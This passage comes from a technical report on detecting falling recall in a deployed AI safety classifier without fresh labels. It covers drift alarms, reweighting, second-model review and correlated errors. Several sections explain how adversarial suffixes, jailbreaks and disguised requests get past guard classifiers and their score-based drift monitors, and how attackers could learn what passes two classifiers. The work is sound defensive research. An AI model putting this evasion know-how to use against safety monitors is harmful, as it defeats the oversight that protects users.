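| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results had a standard deviation of 33 points across repeated runs with 50 inputs. Detectron, an older method, detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the losses with the same number of inputs, but it needs the original training data and retrains a model for each check.

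D3M's main advantage is that it can avoid raising alarms when the data changes but accuracy doesn't fall. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly changed on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that mixed in other age groups, accuracy fell sharply and D3M detected the drop.

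None of these tests involved text or safety, where the rarity of harmful requests would be a serious obstacle. A random batch of 50 requests from the invented service has about a 5% chance of containing any harmful ones. Even if an alternative model caught all 150 extra misses and changed no other decisions, its disagreement with the classifier would rise by only 0.015 percentage points across the day's traffic.

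D3M's alternatives also differ only in the last layer, so if the earlier layers represent a disguised request the same way as a recipe, all the alternatives will treat it as a recipe.

### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

Another approach is to alter old labelled examples until they resemble current traffic, then measure accuracy on them directly. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish changes in the population from changes in the software that prepares a model's inputs. Their procedure has four steps:

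1. Find out which parts of the software have changed, for example from records of failed database lookups.
2. Recreate those faults in the labelled examples.
3. Weight the examples so that their mix matches current traffic, using characteristics that the faults haven't affected.
4. Run the model on the altered examples and compare its answers with the labels.

The weight for each kind of example is its share of traffic now divided by its share before. In the earlier example of a changing language mix, languages other than English grew from 10% to 30% of harmful requests. If their share of all traffic grew in the same way, each test example in those languages would get a weight of 3 and each English example about 0.78. Weighted recall would be 84.5%, compared with 91.5% unweighted, and the operator could calculate it the same day.

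This is correct only if, within each language, harmful requests are as common as before and resemble those in the test set. Weighting also can't help with a language that has no examples in the test set.

The accuracy of a weighting estimate depends on why the inputs changed as well as how they changed. In one experiment, Leest and colleagues used a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. When they simulated users who had become less active, the weighting estimate of the model's F1 score was off by only 1 point. It was off by 16 points when they simulated a failed database lookup that made half the users look inactive. Assuming that nothing had changed would have given a smaller error, 9 points.

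The main experiments used 15 real datasets with simulated faults added, all of them tables rather than text. Twelve came from one public benchmark. When data was missing from those twelve, the average error in estimated F1 was 4.8 points if nothing was assumed to have changed, and 2.6 if both the fault and the change in population were reproduced. For loan defaults with missing data, though, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

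In these tests, the researchers also made estimation easier by giving the method information about which faults they had introduced. Errors grew when they left some faults out. In a simulation of 12 weeks at the music service, the estimates missed a sharp loss of accuracy in the eighth week, when the share of users leaving had nearly doubled. The simulated faults hadn't caused this loss, and Leest and colleagues couldn't establish what had. The real labels would have arrived only after 37 days.

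### Language change, new topics and evasion

A changing mix of languages is the easiest of these shifts to handle if the operator has labelled examples in each language. The operator can combine those examples in the same proportions as current traffic and estimate recall for that mix, which a fixed test set would not allow. Translating old English examples would fill gaps cheaply, but the translations would have the polished prose that makes translated tests unrealistic. Prevalence correction is unsuitable because it relies on harmful requests looking the same in every mix of languages.

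Accuracy is harder to estimate on new topics. The labelled set contains few or no examples of them, so weighting can't help much. Confidence may fall on unfamiliar material, as it did in some earlier tests of guard models, and ATC would then indicate the direction of the change in accuracy. But ATC's estimation error on living things rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points when the varieties were new, so an operator shouldn't rely on the size of the estimated change.

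A revised policy can be invisible to all these methods, because it changes the right labels but not the requests, scores or disagreements.

Deliberate evasion is the worst case, because attackers keep the wordings that the classifier passes. Prevalence correction fails because their requests no longer resemble the old harmful ones. ATC fails because some of these wordings get confident "safe" scores, and the labelled set won't contain the newest ones. Attackers can cause all of this without knowing about the monitor. A probe on the classifier's internal state has a better chance, since it can sometimes find errors that don't show in the score. But Sandoval and Topcu tested new categories of harm, not deliberate evasion.

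Still, many losses have ordinary causes, and label-free estimates of those losses can be much faster than evaluation. An operator that launches a service in a new country can re-estimate recall that evening from the new mix of languages, instead of waiting weeks for the next evaluation. Even an inexact estimate is useful if a sudden drop in it prompts the operator to have people label a sample.

Reproducing the shift seems the most promising approach for a safety classifier, because it handles rare harm better than the others. The harmful examples come from the labelled set, so the operator needs current traffic only to learn what has changed. This approach suits software faults especially well. If a new token limit causes empty replies, the operator can run the stored examples through the system with that limit and count the misses.

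None of these studies tested its method on a safety classifier's live traffic. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* used real comments from large platforms, but it estimated prevalence, not accuracy, and used some fresh labels. The D3M study used real but historical hospital records, and Leest and colleagues simulated their faults. Sandoval and Topcu came closest by testing a widely used guard model, but a language model supplied the labels for their main results, and they state that drift in live deployment is untested.

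## What do drift alarms detect, and what do they miss?

A drift alarm is a statistical test that fires when recent scores or inputs differ from a stored reference sample. It needs no labels and can run on every request, so it can respond within seconds instead of weeks. It shows that the traffic has changed but doesn't estimate accuracy, so someone then has to find out whether the classifier is making more mistakes.

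### Comparing recent traffic with a reference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores. Let F(x) be the share of scores at or below x. The test finds the largest gap between the recent scores and the reference:

D = max over x of | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |

Suppose 90% of the reference scores are 0.1 or lower, but only 60% of the recent ones are. If this gap of 30 percentage points is the largest at any score, D = 0.30. With 100 scores in each sample, chance alone produces a D above 0.19 in about 5% of comparisons, so 0.30 is good evidence of a change.

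A score is a single number, so very different requests can have the same score. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings instead. It first defines the similarity of two embeddings a and b, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The test then compares similarity within each sample to similarity between the samples:

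MMD² = mean k within the reference + mean k within recent traffic − 2 × mean k between them

If two requests from the same sample have an average similarity of 0.6 and two from different samples average 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the requests haven't changed, MMD² should be close to zero. To learn how large it can get by chance, the operator can repeatedly split the reference embeddings at random into two groups and compute MMD² between them.

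Testing embeddings for drift isn't always better than testing a classifier's outputs, even though embeddings contain more information. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways to summarise images before testing for a shift, and testing the outputs of an existing classifier worked best overall. The classifiers in that study had ten outputs, one for each type of image, whereas a typical safety classifier has only one, which gives the test less information.

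### Adding up small changes

Both tests look at one window of recent requests at a time, so a small change can stay below the threshold in every window. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up small deviations over time. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) traces such tests to a 1954 paper by Page. To look for a fall in the number of flags, let z be how many standard deviations today's count is below normal, and update a running total S each day:

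S today = max(0, S yesterday + z − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary variation from building up. The alarm fires when S passes a limit, often 5.

The invented service normally flags 5,945 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 77 if traffic is perfectly steady. When recall falls to 80%, the count drops by 150, or 1.95 standard deviations. S then grows by about 1.45 a day and passes 5 on the fourth day, after about 600 extra misses. False alarms would be about two and a half years apart.

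Real traffic is less steady. If the daily count had a standard deviation of 300, the same drop would be only half of that, and the alarm would take about 38 days on average to go off. Like the flag rate itself, CUSUM can't show whether recall or the harmless traffic has changed.

### Repeated tests

A 5% false alarm rate is reasonable for a test that the operator runs once. If the operator runs it every day on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Testing after every request raises the chance further, but more slowly than the formula suggests because the tests use overlapping data.

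Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data whose distribution never changed. A standard test with a 10% false-alarm rate kept to that rate when they checked it once. When they checked it continuously as data arrived, more than 10% of runs soon had a false alarm.

One remedy is to divide the allowed error among all the tests. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, test number i can have an error rate of

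(6/π²) × 0.05 / i²

These rates add up to at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. But by the 30th test the rate is about one in 30,000, so detecting a loss that starts later requires much stronger evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas found this approach more conservative than a betting test.

A betting test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the average score has changed:

W_t = W_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t (x_t − μ))

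Here x_t is the new score, μ is the normal average and λ_t is the size of the bet. Suppose μ is 0.05, λ_t is always 1 and every new score is 0.25. The money grows by 20% with each request and passes 20 units on the 17th. If the average is still μ, the game is fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 5%. The operator can therefore check after every request and raise the alarm at 20 units, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

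The game is fair only if the software chooses each bet before it sees the score. Leong found that one version of his code used the current score to choose the bet. In a test with a fair coin, that version raised a false alarm in 40% of runs of 500 tosses, compared with 0.7% after he fixed it. None of his reported results used the faulty version. The normal average must also be known and stay fixed, which is a strong assumption for live traffic.

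In a related method, the conformal test martingale, the bets are on how unusual each score is. Leong's version multiplies the money by 0.3 × p^(−0.7), where p is roughly the probability of a score at least as extreme in the reference sample. A score with p = 0.01 multiplies the money by 7.5, and one with p = 0.5 cuts it roughly in half.

### Leong's 800 runs

Leong tested the KS alarm on four classifiers: DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which are small encoders, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which are much larger guard models. He used five kinds of shift:

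- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- code-switched prompts in Singlish, which mixes English with other languages spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes

Each run was a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. After every prompt, the monitor compared the first 100 or 200 scores, used as the reference, with the same number of the most recent scores. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 harmless streams, recorded the largest gap in each and took the 97th percentile of those gaps. This threshold accounts for repeated testing, but only over streams of up to 500 prompts. The invented service receives 500 requests in 43 seconds, so its operators would have to set the threshold using much longer streams.

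Using 20 random orderings and two window sizes brought the total to 800 runs. Leong paired each run with a control stream that had no shift, and counted a success only if the alarm fired after the shift began and the control had no alarm. By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, so the other 106 failed because it fired before the shift, on the control, or both. The share of controls with a false alarm ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa.

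With a window of 100 scores, the successful alarms came 39.7 prompts after the shift on average. The table combines both window sizes and gives the mean delay in prompts:

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Code-switching | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
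| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The longest delay was for Llama Guard on code-switched prompts. Leong suggests, but didn't test, that its scores may change little when surface form changes, so the monitor needs many examples to detect the difference. Adversarial suffixes had the longest delay for DeBERTa but almost the shortest for the two large models, so an operator can't assume that an alarm tuned on one classifier will work equally well on another.

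The other tests also detected these artificial shifts. MMD raised an alarm on the first full window in all 120 runs on three of the shifts, with false alarm rates between 0% and 10% on unshifted windows. The betting test also detected the shift in all 120 runs, and it raised no false alarms in 40 unshifted streams. Leong had earlier reported that the betting test was better than KS at finding weak shifts, but he withdrew the claim because he had given KS only 100 reference scores and the betting test 500. With equal references, KS needed 27.5 prompts on average to detect a shift and the betting test needed 35.7.

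The test martingale had a false alarm rate of at most 1% for every classifier, without being tuned separately for each one. But it missed many weaker shifts on the larger models. In one simulation where shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of traffic, it detected 13% of the shifts for Llama Guard, while KS detected 97%.

### Changed scores and lost accuracy

These results don't measure how well an alarm detects lost accuracy, because the traffic in each run went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a perfect classifier would have scored the two kinds of prompts very differently, and that change in scores would have set off the alarm.

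The data had other faults. In the samples Leong checked, 14–20% of the paraphrases and 20–30% of the code-switched prompts were refusals from the model that was supposed to write them. Removing the refusals he could identify from the paraphrases changed the delays only slightly. His software also cut off the long texts after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still fired, so in those runs it was mostly detecting an unfamiliar format.

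The paper is a preprint with Leong as its only author, and the current version lists nineteen corrections. One fixed an error in the KS calculation. He repeated all 800 runs, and the success rate changed only from 86.6% to 86.8%. The false alarm rates are less certain, because some of the prompts he used to set the thresholds also appeared in the control streams.

Sandoval and Topcu's experiment with new categories of harm, also a simulation, provides a separate check. A KS test on scores raised an alarm in all 100 runs with a shift on Llama Guard 3 and in none of 90 runs without one. Their own monitor, described earlier, fired slightly sooner but was more prone to false alarms. The shift was more gradual than Leong's, and the new items made up a median of 13.4% of traffic when the KS alarm fired.

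### How much of the traffic has to change

In most of Leong's 800 runs, every prompt after the shift was of the new kind. He also simulated a constant mixture of old and new and looked for the smallest share of new prompts that each method could detect at least 80% of the time:

| Method | Smallest detectable share | Mean delay at that share |
|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts |
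| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts |

At a share of 12%, CUSUM detected every shift, after 88 prompts on average. KS detected 55% of them and took 1,421 prompts. KS did worse because changing 12% of scores can create a gap of at most about 0.12 on average between the two distributions, and chance often produces a larger gap between two samples of 100. CUSUM can combine evidence from many such windows.

But 4% is still very large for a safety classifier. On the invented service, it would be 40,000 requests a day, 40 times the number of harmful ones. The KS test would need 200,000. The fall in recall from 95% to 80% changes the outcome of only 150 requests a day, or 0.015% of traffic.

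Larger windows help, but KS would need extremely large ones. If those 150 requests moved from just above the threshold to below it, the largest gap between the distributions would be 0.00015. For two samples of n scores, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

1.36 × √(2/n)

This gives n = 164 million, or more than five months of traffic in each sample. If traffic is steady, counting flags would reveal the fall much sooner, as the CUSUM example showed, because the KS threshold must be high enough to cover chance gaps at every possible score.

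An operator can make harmful requests a larger share of the traffic being monitored by monitoring parts of it separately. If all 1,000 harmful requests came from new accounts that sent 10,000 requests a day in total, they would make up 10% of those accounts' traffic. This works only if the operator happens to divide the traffic in a way that separates the attackers from most other users.

The simulation also favoured the alarms because Leong modelled the new scores on harmful paraphrases, which DeBERTa tends to score higher than ordinary traffic. When recall falls, harmful requests instead get lower scores, which makes them hard to distinguish from the many harmless requests that already score low.

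### Attacks that look like safe traffic

Leong tested this with 22 prompts whose adversarial suffixes had fooled DeBERTa. He streamed them through DeBERTa's monitor in 40 runs with different orderings and window sizes, and the monitor missed them in 38.

DeBERTa scored these prompts as harmful before the attack. With the suffix intact, it scored them at about 0.01, roughly what it gives harmless requests. The attack succeeded by lowering the scores, which also hid it from an alarm that uses only scores. More effective attacks produce scores closer to those of safe traffic.

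Llama Guard's monitor detected the same prompts in 14 of 40 runs. The suffixes hadn't worked on Llama Guard, which gave the prompts an average score of 0.78, far above its normal 0.05. This difference is the reason for comparing two classifiers.

The experiment was small. All 40 runs reused the same 22 prompts, and in four of them the 1,000-character limit removed the suffix, so DeBERTa scored those four as harmful again. The miss rate could be quite different with other attacks. But the explanation doesn't depend on the sample, because a KS test can't separate two groups of requests with the same scores.

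An embedding test might do better, because an attacked prompt can score the same as a recipe but have a very different embedding. Leong's MMD results come from the artificial shifts, not from these 22 prompts. At 0.1% of traffic, such attacks would also have little effect on the average similarities that MMD compares. Rabanser and colleagues say their methods do not defend against worst-case attacks, because inputs can change while the summary of them stays the same.

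### Harmless shifts that trigger alarms

Drift alarms also fire on changes that do no damage. Leong tested harmless prompts that DeBERTa had given low scores, 3,768 in all, from five sources: a public safety dataset, ordinary chats, code, creative writing and longer conversations. When he ran a KS monitor calibrated on the safety dataset alone, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing was the main cause. DeBERTa had scored 62% of the creative prompts as harmful. Leong removed those, but the rest still had a distinctive pattern of scores.

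Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic brought the false alarm rate down to 2.6%. This is easy to do, but a threshold that allows more variation also requires a larger shift before the alarm fires. It is unclear how CUSUM behaves on mixed traffic. In one run its false alarm rate reached nearly 100%, while in another version of the same experiment it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong couldn't reconcile the two results, and until someone does, it is hard to rely on CUSUM to detect a 4% share.

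The table gives some changes on the invented service and what a KS alarm with a window of 100 scores would probably do:

| Change | KS alarm | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A new customer's short stories make up 30% of traffic | Likely | Unchanged |
| An update lowers most scores by 0.1 | Likely | Falls |
| Harmful requests of a familiar kind triple | Unlikely | Unchanged |
| Attackers share a wording that scores 0.01 | Unlikely | Falls |
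| The operator prohibits requests it used to allow | Unlikely | Falls |

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should respond to harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. They simulated two slow changes in the mix of two classes, one that barely affected a classifier's accuracy and one that seriously reduced it. Conformal test martingales, a type of drift alarm, behaved much the same in both cases, even with the correct labels. The only changes the martingales detected consistently were sharp ones.

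People can't reliably judge by intuition which shifts are harmful either. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits handled some distorted images but consistently failed when the digits were moved elsewhere in the image, arguably the change that would trouble a person least.

Their own method tests the error rate directly. It raises an alarm when

lowest plausible current error rate > highest plausible old error rate + tolerance

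The lower limit remains valid however often the operator checks it. The method separates harmful shifts from harmless ones, but it needs labels for at least some current requests. For a safety classifier, the operator would have to apply the method to the miss rate among harmful requests, not the overall error rate.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a cheaper check after an alarm. The operator trains a second model to tell old traffic from new, has people label the requests that this model scores as most typical of the new traffic, and compares the safety classifier's outputs with those labels. If the new traffic is mostly short stories, however, the labeled requests will be mostly short stories too, and the check could miss a handful of new attacks.

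The choice of reference creates a similar problem. With a fixed reference, false alarms become more common as ordinary traffic changes. For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which replaces old traffic with newer traffic. But if recall fell by half a point a week, it would go from 95% to 80% in 30 weeks while staying within about two points of its level in the previous month's reference, so the monitor would gradually come to treat the loss as normal.

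### Abstaining after an alarm

An operator who gets an alarm could make the classifier more cautious while people investigate. Leong tested a method called conformal abstention, which returns a set of plausible labels for each request instead of always choosing one. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on labelled examples and record 1 minus the probability it gave the correct label. A high number means a bad mistake.
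2. Find the value q that about 90% of these numbers don't exceed.
3. For a new request, include each label for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.
4. If the set contains exactly one label, use it. Otherwise abstain, for example by sending the request to a person.

Suppose q is 0.3. A request with a harm score of 0.95 gets the set "harmful", so the system blocks it. At a score of 0.5, neither label qualifies, so the system abstains. If new requests resemble the labelled examples, the coverage, which is the percentage of requests whose set contains the correct label, is at least 90%.

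When the traffic changes, coverage can fall sharply. On paraphrased prompts, it dropped from 91% to 39.5% for DeBERTa and from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard. The usual remedy gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new traffic:

weight of x = P(x in new traffic) / P(x in old traffic)

Leong estimated these weights by training a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. Weighting raised DeBERTa's coverage on paraphrases to 78.5%, but raised its coverage on adversarial suffixes by only 2 points.

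The method failed for the other three classifiers. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Leong had only 300 old examples and 200 new ones, so the regression could separate the two sets perfectly. It then gave nearly all the old examples the minimum weight of 0.1, as if none resembled the new traffic. Reweighting has almost no effect when the weights are nearly equal. The software produced no error, and the effective sample size, a standard measure, looked ideal because it is highest when all weights are equal.

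A control experiment supports this explanation for Text-Moderation. Leong randomly split harmless examples from the same source into two groups, so there was no real difference to find. The regression still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but did hardly better than chance on new ones, because it had mostly memorised the training examples. He didn't run this control on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

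Leong then reduced the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The repair is fragile, since it failed again for ShieldGemma with 64 directions and for both classifiers with 128. He measured the recovery in coverage on only this kind of shift.

Even the successful cases may be less useful than they look. Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained by including both labels. A system that always did this would have 100% coverage but never make a decision. His labelled examples were all harmless and his new ones all harmful, so no weighting could show how the classifier behaves on old harmful requests.

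Overall coverage can also be high when coverage of rare harms is low. The invented service could reach 90% coverage without covering a single harmful request, because 99.9% of its requests are harmless. *VX-One* (2026) reports a milder case in a malware detector. Over twelve weeks of changing data, coverage stayed between 89.5% and 93.5%, although coverage of malicious files fell to 88.4% in one week. On a separate test set made up almost entirely of unfamiliar malware families, coverage of malicious files was only 27%.

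Abstention wouldn't stop the attacks that fooled DeBERTa either. If the monitor misses them, the system never becomes more cautious. Even if it did, at q = 0.3 a harmful request with a score of 0.01 would get a set containing only "safe", and the system would let it through.

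## Can a second model stand in for the missing labels?

A second model can judge a request within seconds, and its judgements can serve as proxy labels when there are no human labels. An operator can run another classifier beside the first and log their disagreements, have a slower and stronger model review stored traffic, or train a model to predict when the classifier is wrong. None of these methods works well on requests that both models get wrong.

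### Logging disagreements

Leong's alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed most of the attacks that had fooled DeBERTa, because they scored like safe traffic. A classifier that the attacker hasn't targeted may still recognise them. Leong took 49 prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack and scored them with other classifiers. He counted an attack as detected if DeBERTa's score differed from the other classifier's by more than it did on 95% of unattacked prompts.

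Llama Guard 3 detected 37 of the 49 and Text-Moderation detected 46. Together they detected 48, and adding a third classifier did not raise that number. When Leong replaced the attack text with random text of the same length, the alarm with Llama Guard fired on only six, so the alarm wasn't just reacting to gibberish.

General-purpose language models can do the same job. GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 prompts and wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. Most of the models he tested gave harmful prompts about the same average score with or without the attack text, which suggests that they were detecting the request itself.

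In another test, disagreement between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 detected only one of 50 harmful prompts. Some of the prompts contained attack text written to fool DeBERTa. Both GPT models rated the prompts harmful, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.78, so they rarely disagreed.

This case shows that agreement between two models doesn't indicate whether their scores are correct, because the gap is small whether both are right or both are wrong. No harmful content was missed here, but if both models had wrongly scored a harmful request at about 0.03, they would have agreed just as closely and the request would have gone through.

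Harmless traffic also produces disagreements. Suppose the invented service adds a second classifier with a recall of 95%, a false positive rate of 0.5% and errors independent of the first one's. At first, the second classifier flags about 5,018 requests a day that the first passed, including 48 harmful ones. After the first classifier's recall falls to 80%, the second flags 5,160 such requests, including 190 harmful ones. The total rises by only 3%, which is easy to overlook.

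The log is more useful for choosing which requests to review. About one in 27 of those 5,160 requests is a real miss, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them a day would find about 37 misses a day. If the reviewer read 1,000 randomly chosen requests a day instead, they would find one miss every five days.

An attacker who targets both models does better. Leong simulated such an attacker with full access to two versions of DeBERTa from the same training run. After the attack, 11 of 20 prompts passed both classifiers, including six of the 13 that both had originally flagged. The other five had already passed at least one classifier. Few outsiders have such access, and none of 50 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa alone changed Llama Guard's decision. The second classifier is therefore most useful while attackers can't observe it. If the operator blocks requests because the classifiers disagree, attackers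 can start to learn what passes both.

### Reviewing stored traffic

In 2025, Anthropic hoped its offline classifiers would find the jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discovered new ones. It also planned to run the classifiers on its bug-bounty traffic to check whether they detected testers getting past the safeguards.

The February 2026 report in which Anthropic gave this work lower priority doesn't explain why the results were hard to act on, but rare harm alone could make them so. Suppose a strong model reads everything that the invented service's classifier passed, catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

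| Classifier's recall | Real misses found per day | False finds per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 994 | 1,039 |
| 80% | 180 | 994 | 1,174 |

The total rises by 13%, a clearer sign than the 2.5% drop in flags. But an operator who accepted the reviewing model's count would think the classifier missed over 1,000 harmful requests a day even when it was working normally. People have to label some of the requests the reviewing model finds to correct the count. Because the review happens afterwards, the operator can respond to a request that is actually harmful only by banning the account or improving the classifier.

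Reviewing everything with a strong model is expensive, too. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a cheaper way to monitor the quality of an AI product's output. A cheap model scores every item, a strong model scores a sample, and software uses the strong model's scores to correct the cheap ones. This method detected an artificial loss of quality confined to one topic at 21% to 43% of the cost of having the strong model score everything. Li had to test each topic separately, because a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild version of the loss.

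OpenAI also reviews traffic after the fact, and lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as one layer of its protection against cyber misuse, along with classifiers and the model's refusals. The developer documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, describes a separate system that looks for misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by the model, and raises alerts without delaying replies. OpenAI's safety overview of the same model reports that when the model is used internally, the company monitors complete records of its work, including its written reasoning. Looking for misalignment is a different task from finding harmful requests that a classifier missed, so the alerts wouldn't provide an estimate of recall.

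### Predicting the classifier's mistakes

Some customers' contracts forbid the operator's staff to read their traffic, so people can't label it at all. *CorrectGuard*, by three Microsoft researchers, presents a method for such services, provided that another model may read the text:

1. Run the guardrail on labelled public examples and record whether each decision was right.
2. Give these records to a second model, either as training data or as examples in its prompt.
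3. For each live request, have the second model predict whether the guardrail's decision is right.

The second model needs only the request and the decision, so the method also works with a hosted classifier that doesn't reveal its scores.

The team tested it on three guardrails and 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden injections, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless text. As in Fomin's tests, they left out one dataset at a time and measured accuracy on it. The most successful version was the in-context method, in which GPT-5.4 read an instruction and ten labelled examples before each prediction.

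The simplest alternative is to assume that the guardrail is always right. That assumption is correct exactly as often as the guardrail is, so the gain is the difference between the second model's accuracy and the guardrail's. The table shows the most accurate in-context variant for each guardrail:

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Accuracy of the predictions | Gain | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
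| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 25.8 points | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 11.2 points | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 13.6 points | 62% |

The researchers report gains of 10 to 26 percentage points across all the in-context variants, although their results also include one of 8.5 points. The method worked unevenly across the 13 datasets, and for Qwen3Guard, the variant in the table helped on only six.

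The gains were larger for the weakest guardrail, and arithmetic explains much of this. Let e be the share of the guardrail's decisions that are wrong, R the share of those errors that the second model finds, and f the share of correct decisions that it wrongly doubts. Then

gain = e × R − (1 − e) × f

Suppose R is 60% and f is 10%. If the guardrail is wrong 30% of the time, the gain is 18 − 7 = 11 points. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the gain is 6 − 9 = −3 points, and the operator would do better to assume that every decision is right. The gain falls as the guardrail improves because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that the second model can wrongly flag.

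The invented service's classifier is wrong on only about 0.5% of requests, because nearly all its traffic is harmless. With the same R and f, the second model would correctly mark about 3,100 decisions a day as doubtful and incorrectly mark about 99,500. Only around 120 of the marked decisions would involve harmful requests that the classifier had missed.

A ranking is more useful than a verdict here because it lets the operator review just the most doubtful decisions. With the best ranking for each guardrail, an operator who accepted an error rate of up to 15% could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of the guardrail's decisions and send the rest elsewhere. Without ranking, the error rates were 33% to 44%. The researchers recommend their method for ranking decisions and abstaining from doubtful ones, but not for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy, because of the poor calibration mentioned earlier.

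They also tested a version for services where not even a model is allowed to read the text. The second model received only an embedding of each request, reduced to ones and zeros with noise added. The gains were 0.9 points for Granite Guardian, −0.5 for Qwen3Guard and 3.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard, so this much privacy removed most of the benefit.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the classifier and the reviewing model each miss 20% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they have identical blind spots, both miss 20%, and the second model finds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

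share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both miss rates are 20%, this equals 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The table applies this formula to the invented service after its recall has fallen to 80%. The last column shows the recall the operator would calculate by treating the second model's labels as correct, even if that model never flagged a harmless request.

| Correlation of errors | Harmful requests missed by both | Misses found, out of 200 | Apparent recall |
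|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 160 | 80% |
| 0.21 | 7.4% | 126 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 80 | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 100% |

If the two models' errors are independent, the estimate of the classifier's recall is correct, even though the second model misses a fifth of the harmful requests. As their errors become more correlated, the estimate increasingly overstates recall, and the operator may conclude that nothing is wrong.

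*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. At that level, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is worth only 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes. Adding reviewing models therefore helps much less than adding the same number of independent ones would.

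A stronger reviewing model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. A different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make such decisions and found that the two kinds tended to make the same mistakes, and that passing cases from one to the other gained little.

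These studies mostly concern general judging tasks, but Alotaibi and Ahmed studied safeguards. They attacked seven protections around an older open model, including a guard classifier, two probes and a text filter. Similar harmful requests tended to get past different protections, but no pair of protections had a correlation measurably above 0.62, the correlation between two runs of the same attack with no protection. Much of the correlation apparently arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed tailored the attack to each protection, so their figures don't give the correlation on identical prompts that the formula requires.

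Two models' errors can correlate just because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half of the harmful requests are disguised, and two unrelated models each miss 5% of the blunt requests and 35% of the disguised ones. Each model misses 20% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both models miss 6.25% of the requests, not the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall.

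On average, Young's guard models misclassified 96.8% of prompts with a business pretext. Two models with that error rate would both misclassify at least 93.6% of them, however different their designs. A second model helps most against an attack built to fool one classifier, as in Leong's experiment, and least against a disguise that fools classifiers in general.

### When the reviewing model changes

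A change in the reviewing model can also look like a loss of accuracy in the classifier. In the example above, a fall in the classifier's recall raised the reviewing model's daily finds from 1,039 to 1,174. If the classifier stayed the same but an update raised the reviewing model's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.114%, the total would rise by about as much. An update that made the reviewing model more lenient could hide a real loss by canceling out the extra finds.

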